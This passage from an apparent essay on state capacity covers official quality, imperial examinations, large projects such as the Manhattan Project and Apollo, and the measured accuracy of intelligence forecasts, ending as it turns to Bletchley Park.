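Good buyers mostly set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Measures of corruption were weak predictors of who paid too much, which agrees with the Italian finding that most waste benefits no official. Who carries out a policy also affects whether it works. When Russia favored domestic goods by paying only 85% of the winning bid if the goods were foreign, prices fell by 12% for the least effective quarter of buyers and by 0.7% for the most effective. Individuals also matter in work that is harder to standardize. *Selecting Top Bureaucrats* (Dahis, Schiavon and Scot, 2025) estimates that individual judges account for at least 23% of the variation in the output of Brazilian courts.

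How an organization manages its officials also seems to matter. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combines engineers' assessments of 4,700 Nigerian public projects with a survey of the agencies responsible. Agencies that gave their officials one standard deviation more autonomy completed about 18% more of their projects' work. Those that relied one standard deviation more on incentives and monitoring completed about 14% less. The International Growth Centre (2017) reports a similar pattern in Ghana.

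Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this if monitoring drew officials' attention to whatever was easiest to measure. But these are correlations, and ministers may watch an office more closely because its projects are already in trouble. The colonial governors had plenty of autonomy, and some used it to exempt the settler elite from taxes. Autonomy probably works best where officials have some other reason to do the job well.

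### Self-governing villages in Vietnam

A state can also get more done by leaving decisions to people who aren't its officials. *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam* (Dell, Lane and Querubin, 2018) compares nearby villages on either side of a boundary drawn in 1698. The Vietnamese state of Dai Viet organized the villages to the east more than 150 years before the French colonized the area, but organized those to the west, on the edge of the Khmer (Cambodian) empire, only a few decades before. Dai Viet told each village how much tax and how many soldiers to supply, and an elected village council decided who would contribute. Under the Khmer, peasants paid tribute to powerful landowners.

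Household consumption is now about a third higher on the Dai Viet side, although both sides have had the same national governments since the French arrived. Between 1969 and 1973, people there were nearly twice as likely to take part in local civic organizations. Dell and colleagues argue that habits of cooperation outlasted the old state. They also present historical evidence that political struggles elsewhere, rather than differences between the villages, determined where the boundary ran. This is only one boundary, and other events over three centuries may have contributed to the gap. But the quality of senior officials can't easily explain it. Dai Viet selected them by examination, and very few came from this region.

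### China's examinations

Dai Viet had taken its examinations from China, where the state used them to recruit officials, with interruptions, from about 600 until 1905. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), examiners marked papers without names, and clerks recopied the answers so that nobody could recognize the handwriting. In *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) compared prefectures with and without prominent elite families. After these reforms, the share of successful candidates who were commoners rose more in prefectures with such families, and those prefectures had less unrest. The state seems to have gained support as well as capable officials.

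*Civil Examinations and Meritocracy in Late Imperial China* (Princeton Alumni Weekly, 2016), a notice of a book by the historian Benjamin Elman, reports that about 1% of millions of candidates passed. A large population helps a state to be this selective, but each further increase in population helps less. The table assumes that examination scores follow a bell curve, and all figures are in standard deviations above the average candidate.

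| Share of candidates hired | Recruits' average score | Their job performance, if its correlation with scores is 0.5 | The same, if the correlation is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 2.36 |

If a state hires 1% of its candidates, and their selection scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance in office, raising the correlation to 0.7 improves the quality of its officials more than attracting ten times as many candidates. China's examinations tested mainly literature and ethics, which may have been only loosely related to governing. In *Meritocracy Reimagined*, Peng therefore disputes that the system was a meritocracy, and adds that people could reach office in other ways and that access differed between regions.

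Connections continued to matter after the examination. Bai and Jia (2026), in *Meritocracy and the Networks It Forged*, traced 24,269 people from 112 national examinations under the Qing dynasty (1644–1905). High marks improved their chances of reaching top office, and so did ties to powerful examiners. Each advantage helped more when a person also had the other. An observer who saw talented people at the top could easily have missed how much they owed to their examiners.

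China's civil service examinations may have done the most harm by keeping candidates from other work while they studied. *The Needham Puzzle* (Lin 1995) uses this to help explain why China led the world in technology for centuries and then fell behind. Early inventions came mostly from the everyday experience of farmers and craftsmen, so a country with more people had more chances to stumble on something useful. Later inventions depended more on science and controlled experiments, but China's most talented people were memorizing the classics. If Lin is right, the returns to a larger population fell when the method of invention changed.

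The abolition of the examinations in 1905 provides a partial test. Each prefecture had a quota of successful candidates, so abolition took away more opportunities where quotas were higher. *Farewell to Confucianism* (2017) compares prefectures between 1896 and 1910. After abolition, people in prefectures with higher quotas tended to found more modern firms, and more of them went to study in Japan. Some of the students may have seen a foreign degree as a new way into government, but the new firms suggest that the examinations had kept able people out of business.

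That doesn't show that the examinations prevented an industrial revolution, since most of the world had no such system and didn't industrialize early either. The long-term effects may even be positive. Shi (2024), in *The Long Shadow of the Imperial Examination System*, agrees that the examinations drew talent away from science under the Ming and Qing dynasties, but finds that their legacy promotes innovation and new businesses in China today, partly through higher levels of education.

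### War and the survival of states

If good officials made states much stronger, we would expect well-staffed states to have conquered the others. To some extent they did. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He argued that war favored rulers who could raise money and soldiers, and that preparing for war forced them to build an administration. A simple way to see what officials contribute is

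resources for war = population × income per head × share the state can raise

In the eighteenth century, Britain had about a third of France's population but raised roughly twice the share of national income in taxes. If incomes per person had been equal, this higher share would have given Britain two thirds of France's revenue instead of one third. Britain could also borrow more cheaply. The historian John Brewer attributed much of this to the excise service, which trained its tax collectors, inspected their work and grew to nearly 5,000 people by the 1780s. Britain won most of its wars against France between 1689 and 1815, though the English Channel and a series of allies also helped.

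War doesn't strengthen every state. Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth, who analyzed 374 battles, argue that once money became decisive in war, united countries invested in tax collection and divided ones stopped competing. In Poland-Lithuania, a single member of parliament could block legislation, and the country struggled to pay for a large army. By 1795 its neighbors had split all of its territory among themselves.

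A state with good administration can still be conquered. China had perhaps the most elaborate civil service in the world, but the Mongols conquered the country in the thirteenth century and the Manchus did in the seventeenth, though the Chinese vastly outnumbered both. The Manchus then kept the examinations and governed through Chinese officials for more than 250 years, so a bureaucracy that can't prevent a conquest can still be very useful to the conquerors.

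Defeated states can also copy the winners. After Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, its government reformed the army and the administration, and in 1813 Prussia joined the coalition that drove him out of Germany. Copying and alliances make it hard for one well-run state to stay far ahead of the rest.

### How large a nation can be

Even a state with excellent officials may grow larger than its citizens want. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore note that a larger population can share the cost of an army, a parliament or a currency. But the people of a larger country also differ more in language, customs and political views, and they all live under the same government.

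In their model, people live evenly spread along a line, with each nation's capital at its center. Distance stands for differences in preferences as well as geography. A government costs the same however many people it serves. Let K be that cost in millions of dollars, S the population in millions, and d what a person loses when another million people live between them and the capital. Then

average burden per person = K/S + dS/4

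Each person's burden is their tax plus the average loss from distance. It is lowest when the population S equals 2√(K/d), where K is the government's yearly cost and d is the rate at which losses rise with distance. If K is $8 billion and d is $20 per million people, the best size is 40 million people, each of whom pays $200 in tax and loses $200 on average from distance.

People at the border pay the same tax but live twice as far from the capital as the average citizen. They would prefer a nation of size S = √(2K/d), or about 28 million people. When people can vote on borders, the model produces nations of this smaller size, and therefore about 41% more nations than would be best overall. The government could pay border regions to stay, but the majority may not want it to. A dictator who can ignore the border regions builds a country that is too large.

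This limit would remain even if every order reached every village unchanged, because citizens disagree about what the orders should be. Federal countries reduce the problem by letting regions run their own schools and police, which lowers d. Free trade helps small countries survive, since their firms can sell abroad. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, although most of the increase came from the end of colonial empires and the breakup of the Soviet Union.

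Military threats, by contrast, favor larger countries. If they quadrupled the cost of government in the example, the best size would double to 80 million. Countries can avoid some of this pressure to be larger by joining an alliance such as NATO, which lets them share the cost of defense without living under one another's laws.

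## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and other large projects

A state can also try to get ahead of its rivals by putting many able people to work on a single problem. The two standard examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed Americans on the Moon. The costs in the table come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), written for the US Congress. The workforce figures come from *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) and *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2023).

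| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years of spending | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of national output in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | about 411,000 (all of NASA, with contractors) |
| Time from final approval to success | 2 years 7 months | 8 years 2 months |

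Only a small part of the Manhattan Project's workforce, or of NASA's, did research. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had just over 2,500 staff at the end of the war, including engineers and administrators. That was 2% of the project's peak workforce. Universities supplied about 7,000 people, or 1.7% of NASA's workforce, in 1965, though NASA and its contractors also employed scientists.

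The total number of people who worked on the project was also much higher than the peak figure, because many came and went. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. At Hanford, where the project made plutonium, a fifth of construction workers left every month, so the average job lasted about five months. A project can continue with that much turnover only if most of its jobs are easy to learn.

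### Where the money went

The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84% of that went to Hanford and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, 4% to Los Alamos, and another 4% to other research and development. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, reports that 73% of all spending went on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off costs. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

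Doubling the research budget would therefore have raised the total cost by only about 8%. When the factories cost so much more than the scientists, it makes sense to hire every good scientist who might save a few weeks, even if each one adds less than the last.

These figures also make the Manhattan Project better evidence of what a few thousand researchers can do with a large industry behind them than of what 125,000 minds can do by thinking together. At one Oak Ridge plant, for example, operators watched dials and turned knobs without knowing that they were enriching uranium.

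The Manhattan Project shows why output per head can be the wrong measure. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium. With a tenth of its capacity, Oak Ridge would have taken ten times as long to collect enough uranium, and the war would have ended first. A wasteful project that produced enough in time was worth more to the government than an efficient one that didn't.

### How the Manhattan Project worked

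Only 0.72% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly different weight. The alternative was plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale, so the project tried several at once. At Oak Ridge, one plant used magnets to bend streams of uranium and another forced uranium gas through a barrier with very fine pores, while reactors at Hanford made plutonium.

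Suppose each method independently has a 50% chance of working in time. One method succeeds half the time, and at least one of three succeeds 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A fourth would add only about six percentage points. Trying the methods one after another would be cheaper but slower. Trying them in parallel is one of the few ways that money and extra people can speed up a search whose individual steps can't be split among more workers.

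The uranium methods worked best together. Wellerstein explains in *The Manhattan Project* that a third plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, the gas plant raised that to 23%, and the magnets brought it to an average of 84%. The project had also looked at spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, but gave up on them by 1944. German and Austrian scientists in the Soviet Union perfected centrifuges after the war, and these later became the standard method. The managers had abandoned what turned out to be the best technology, but this didn't matter because they had other methods.

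Having a second option mattered even more at Los Alamos. The laboratory originally planned to use a gun to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. On July 17, according to the Department of Energy's *Implosion Necessity*, the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun. Without another design, the $390 million spent on Hanford would contribute nothing to the war.

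The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had already been working on an alternative, implosion, as a low priority. It involved surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeezing it from all sides at once. The mathematician John von Neumann had visited in late 1943 and suggested that a faster implosion would be more symmetrical and need less plutonium. Oppenheimer now reorganized the laboratory around implosion. He merged several divisions that had followed academic disciplines into mixed groups for problems such as the explosives. On July 16, 1945, almost exactly a year after the gun's failure, the first implosion device exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT.

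That test settled whether the project had succeeded, and nobody could change its result by argument. Most managers of research have to rely on reports, patents or the opinions of people who want more funding, and all of these are open to the gaming that Holmström described.

The project's leaders also had unusual freedom to act. President Roosevelt approved the program, apparently without consulting anyone beyond his scientific advisers. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what Stine calls a "blank check", without knowing what it was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had priority in getting the country's labor and materials. Secrecy and wartime powers spared him much of the lobbying that slows other large organizations. For the same reasons, hardly anyone outside the project could have stopped it if it had been a mistake.

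### What four years of monopoly bought

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies had supplied the design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. In 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design. So spying probably shortened the American monopoly by only two or three years.

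The stolen design doesn't seem to have made the Soviet project much smaller. Wellerstein mentions estimates that about 600,000 people worked on it, slightly more than on the American one. The figure is second-hand, and the Soviet project relied heavily on prisoners, so the comparison is rough. Still, we would expect the two projects to be similar in size if factories, rather than ideas, were the main expense.

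The bombs helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much they contributed compared with the Soviet Union's entry into the war. Afterwards, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still offer Western Europe some protection. But it didn't keep the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948, and Stalin still rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

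One reason is that the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union. Another is that a threat to destroy Soviet cities over a dispute about Prague or Berlin was hard to believe. Some Americans proposed attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, but the government refused. We can't know how far Stalin would have gone without the monopoly, so it may have prevented more than the record shows, but it didn't give the United States control over its main rival.

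### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union led the space race at first, putting the first satellite and the first person into orbit. In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, left most of the work to private companies, which employed about nine tenths of its total workforce in 1965. NASA kept the authority to decide how the parts would fit together. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969.

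Soviet leaders approved a Moon landing only in 1964. Their program suffered from rivalry between design bureaus, each with its own political patrons. Sergei Korolev, who had launched the first satellite, quarreled over fuels with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, and had to turn to a maker of jet engines instead. The first stage of Korolev's N1 rocket needed 30 engines, compared with five for the American Saturn V. NASA test-fired complete first stages on the ground. The Soviet program had no stand for this, so engineers found the rocket's faults in flight. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and one destroyed its launch pad 17 days before the American landing.

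Surprisingly, the Soviet program was the more divided one, despite the country's centrally planned economy. But it also started later and had less money, which would explain why it skipped the ground tests. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the failure was due to poor organization.

### Other projects that fell short

Wartime Germany never made a serious attempt to build an atomic bomb, though it is often cited as an example of a failed bomb project. Army officials reviewed the research in early 1942 and judged a bomb feasible, but too expensive and too slow to affect a war they expected to win soon. Wellerstein therefore attributes the outcome to a decision about resources and risk rather than to ignorance. German physicists understood much of the science, but Germany never built industrial plants like those at Oak Ridge.

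Germany spent heavily on the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the army's rocket program burdened the German economy about as much as the Manhattan Project burdened the American one. The missile was a remarkable technical achievement, but it had little effect on the war because it carried only about a ton of explosive and often missed its target by miles.

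Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar problem in peacetime. In 1982 the trade ministry brought together researchers from the leading electronics companies to build computers that would reason by logic, using many processors at once. The ministry spent about $400 million over ten years. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialized ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Later progress in AI came mainly from neural networks, which learn from data.

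American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis cost $118 billion over 35 years (in 2008 dollars), more in total than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Stine reports that people generally consider it less successful, mainly because its aims sometimes conflicted, such as cheap energy and a clean environment, and because private customers had to want the results, whereas the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. The government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation, for example, closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again. Spending on energy research was also a smaller share of national output, at 0.1% in its peak year.

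### Late and over budget

Most large projects cost more than planned, including the successful ones. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project spent $1.3 billion in those years, nearly nine times as much. In December 1942 its scientific leaders expected to have six bombs by the middle of 1945, but by early August they had built three, including the test device. Apollo stayed close to its early public estimate of $20 billion, mainly because NASA's head, James Webb, had added $8 billion or more to his staff's figure before passing it on.

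*How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 large projects. Only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The average cost overrun was 157% for the Olympic Games, 120% for nuclear power stations and 73% for computing projects, but just 1% for solar power. Flyvbjerg argues that solar overruns are small because a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders improve with practice and a mistake affects only a small part.

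An overrun measures the gap between a project's result and its forecast, and sponsors who want approval have good reason to forecast low. An overrun therefore doesn't prove that a project was inefficient, and Flyvbjerg's figures are better evidence that plans for large projects are unreliable than that returns fall with size.

### Effects on the wider economy

Supporters of large research projects often expect them to benefit the rest of the economy. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) tested this for the space race. NASA may have chosen contractors in places that were about to grow anyway, so Kantor and Whalley needed a measure of space technology that didn't depend on NASA's choices. They took one from declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology, then used patents from before 1958 to find the American industries and counties that already specialized in similar work.

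In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley and Kantor say that businesses in these places grew by 35% to 50% relative to others. But they found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties, and little sign that productivity rose, even by 1992. According to Florida State University (2026), each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The data cover only manufacturing in large urban counties, so they would miss benefits to universities, service industries or other countries. Kantor explains the limited gains by saying that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and produced little new knowledge.

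Wartime research seems to have had wider effects. The Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and many other problems, and it started the atomic program before the army took over. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places that received more of this money later produced more patents and more high-tech jobs in the same fields, at least until the 1970s. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, they note that people who want to repeat the wartime success often cite the Manhattan Project instead of this broader effort, and they warn against assuming that either would work as well in other settings.

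### When concentrated talent delivered

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both began after scientists had answered the most basic questions. Physicists knew by 1939 that splitting uranium atoms releases energy, and engineers in 1961 knew how to put a capsule into orbit. Many teams could share the enormous amount of engineering that remained. In 1971 President Nixon called for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer, but cancer is many diseases, and biologists didn't yet understand what caused most of them. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991, and much of the fall since then is due to less smoking.

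Both projects also had a clear goal whose completion anyone could check, enough money to test or replace doubtful parts, and leaders who could reassign people when a plan failed. The Soviet Moon program had an equally clear goal, but lacked the money and the unified leadership. These conditions seem to help, but we can't estimate how much each one matters, or the value of β, from a handful of cases.

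The famous cases are also a biased sample. In March 1961, two months before he proposed the Moon landing, Kennedy canceled a program to build a nuclear-powered bomber. It had taken 15 years and about $1 billion, and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power. Few people remember it. Suppose that 20 of 100 such projects succeed, and that half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures become famous. People will then remember ten successes and four failures, and conclude that large projects succeed 71% of the time instead of 20%.

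The Manhattan Project came close to being one of the failures. Wellerstein points out that if the project had taken a few months longer, the war could easily have ended before any bomb was ready.

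## Intelligence agencies and the accuracy of their forecasts

Researchers can score some of the work of intelligence agencies, because analysts make predictions that later turn out true or false. The results are rarely as clear as the Trinity test, which showed that the Manhattan Project had worked. Intelligence agencies have carefully selected staff, secret sources and large budgets.

The US government asked Congress for $131.9 billion for intelligence in fiscal year 2027. Of this, $81.9 billion is for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA among others (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026), and $50 billion is for military intelligence (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). Congress has recently approved less, giving the national program $73.3 billion in 2025 (ODNI, *DNI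 Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025) and the military one $30.9 billion in 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). Official staffing figures are rare, but in 2009 Dennis Blair, then the director of national intelligence, put the workforce at 200,000 people.

Much of the intelligence budget pays for satellites, interception and other ways of collecting information, and the group that writes a forecast can be very small. The budget is therefore a poor measure of how many people think about any one question.

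### Scoring Canadian analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts attached a probability to each forecast. Outside experts later judged what had happened.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 75% scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

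The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling apart events that would happen and events that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with the formula

new probability = fᵃ / [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ]

where f is the original probability and a, which they set at 2.2, controls how far forecasts move towards 0 or 1. A forecast of 75% becomes 92%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

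About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, and others had no number at all. The average score stayed below 0.10 when either group was included under cautious assumptions. A more serious objection is that the questions may have been easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) points out that more than half of the forecasts were almost perfect and that 59% looked less than six months ahead. A forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather hardly changes, can get a better score than an equally skilled one in St. Louis.

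### Forecasting tournaments

A tournament avoids part of this problem by giving everyone the same questions. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research arm, paid five teams to forecast world events. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier formula. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers. It beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock and Mellers report that the project's best teams had Brier scores close to those of the Canadian analysts over similar time spans.

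*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that forecasting skill was surprisingly stable over time. People did better if they scored well on reasoning tests, knew more about politics and were open-minded. Training in probability helped, and so did working in a team whose members shared information. AI Impacts reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The project called the top 2% of participants "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

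Combining forecasts helps because people's mistakes partly cancel out, but only the mistakes they don't share. If N equally skilled forecasters each have an average squared error of E, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

squared error of their average = E × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

When ρ is 0.4, averaging ten people's forecasts removes 54% of the squared error, and averaging a thousand removes only 60%. After the first few dozen people, finding better forecasters, or ones who make different mistakes, helps much more than adding similar ones.

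Adding weak forecasters to a team can make its forecasts less accurate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of the ten best AI programs nearly matched ten professional forecasters in summer 2026, scoring 0.26 points per question below them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

### Did amateurs beat analysts by 30%?

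The tournament is best known for the claim that amateurs forecast 30% better than professional analysts with access to secrets. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, trace the claim to the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius. In November 2013 he wrote, citing a participant, that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepts. Nobody has published the data behind his statement.

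The main evidence comes from a later study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, who compared forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network, where analysts bet points on events. The project's method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. The analysts' market had relatively little trading, and its prices were not adjusted in this way.

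The advantage disappeared when both sides used a market. The research consultancy Arb (2022) reports in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that the volunteers' market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the average volunteer did notably worse than the intelligence community. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, though several other methods were almost as accurate. In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) still credited superforecasters with a lead of more than 30% over analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler now say that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that their company's website had added to the confusion.

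The study therefore supports a claim about how to combine judgments well. It is still awkward for the agencies, because volunteers reading the news matched analysts who had secret information, at least on these questions. However, the analysts may have been betting outside their specialties, and a public tournament can't include questions about things that only a spy or a satellite could reveal.

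### Written reports against a market

Analysts normally write their forecasts in words rather than bet on them. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports and posted them as questions on the classified prediction market. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome and the reports' were 0.416 away. The market's lead was no larger on questions posted long after the report came out, so newer information probably doesn't explain it.

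But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, noticed that the readers had also given their own opinions, which were as accurate as the market's forecasts.

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own opinions before reading | 0.194 |
| Reports, as readers interpreted them | 0.252 |
| Readers' own opinions after reading | 0.150 |

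Taken at face value, the reports' forecasts were no more accurate than always answering 50%. Mandel argues that the readers' own views influenced their interpretations and that guessing what a report meant added errors. Stastny and Lehner found that interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader. If five specialists can't agree on what a report predicts, some of its authors' knowledge is lost before anyone can use it.

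About 18 of the 99 events happened, and both the market and the reports overestimated their chances. Forecasting 18% for every event would have scored roughly 0.15, better than the market, though that rate was known only afterwards. On the Canadian analysts' questions, the same kind of constant forecast would have scored 0.24, and the analysts did far better. Some of the difference may be because the analysts chose what to forecast, while Stastny and Lehner wrote questions that the reports had often not addressed directly.

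### Getting forecasts to decision-makers

The classified market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. Its funding ended in 2020. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 officials about the reasons. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, and 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities. An anonymous crowd threatens people who have built careers on their expertise, and no agency wanted to take over the market from IARPA. Companies have similarly lost interest in their own prediction markets.

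Leaders can make serious mistakes when forecasts leave out numbers. In 1961, American military planners gave an invasion of Cuba by exiles about a 30% chance of success. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant that the odds were not very good, but Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed within days.

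Officials also overrate their own judgment. Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 estimates from nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 countries for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. When the officials were 90% sure, they were right only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). The Canadian analysts were underconfident, perhaps because managers and colleagues reviewed their work. Two minutes of training noticeably improved the officials' answers, so at least part of the problem is easy to fix.

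### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' most authoritative kind of report, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

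The commission blamed both collection and analysis. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and the CIA had hardly any sources inside the weapons programs. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence was handling him, and American analysts couldn't question him. Some CIA officers doubted his story, but their doubts didn't change the estimate.

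Analysts also assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had before, so they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq tried to buy aluminum tubes, the CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's centrifuge experts thought the tubes were probably for rockets. The experts were right, but most agencies sided with the CIA.

Agreement between agencies was weak evidence because they relied on the same few sources and the same assumption. Their errors were so highly correlated (ρ close to 1 in the averaging formula) that another hundred analysts with the same information would hardly have helped.

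The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but its mandate didn't cover how leaders used those conclusions. In 2008 a majority of the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the Bush administration had presented some of the claims as more certain than the intelligence justified.

### The attacks of September 2001

Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, the agencies had collected important facts but had not brought them together. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA put both men on a watchlist only in late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack one of the planes.

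In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that the bureau check flight schools for extremists. A month later, agents in Minneapolis who didn't know about the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behavior had alarmed his instructors. The FBI as a whole had more of the relevant facts than any one agent did, as in the experiments in which each student knew only some of the facts about the candidates.

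The main failure before the September 11 attacks was that intelligence agencies didn't share information, though the 9/11 Commission also criticized how two administrations had responded to the threat from al-Qaeda. The commission couldn't say whether better sharing would have stopped the attacks. The clues are also much easier to pick out now than they were at the time, among thousands of other reports.

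Sharing information more widely raises the risk of leaks. After 2001, the US government gave far more people access to secret networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, used that access to leak about 250,000 diplomatic cables. An agency that can't fully trust its members has to withhold some information from them to protect its secrets, even though this leaves them less informed.

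Missing one attack hardly affects an average accuracy score. If the Canadian analysts had given a 0% chance to one more event that happened, their average would have worsened by less than 0.001. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only mistake was to miss World War III shouldn't expect public praise.

### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked on a problem that suited a large organization. The German Enigma machine scrambled messages with rotating wheels and a board of plugs, and its operators changed the settings every day. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain in 1939.

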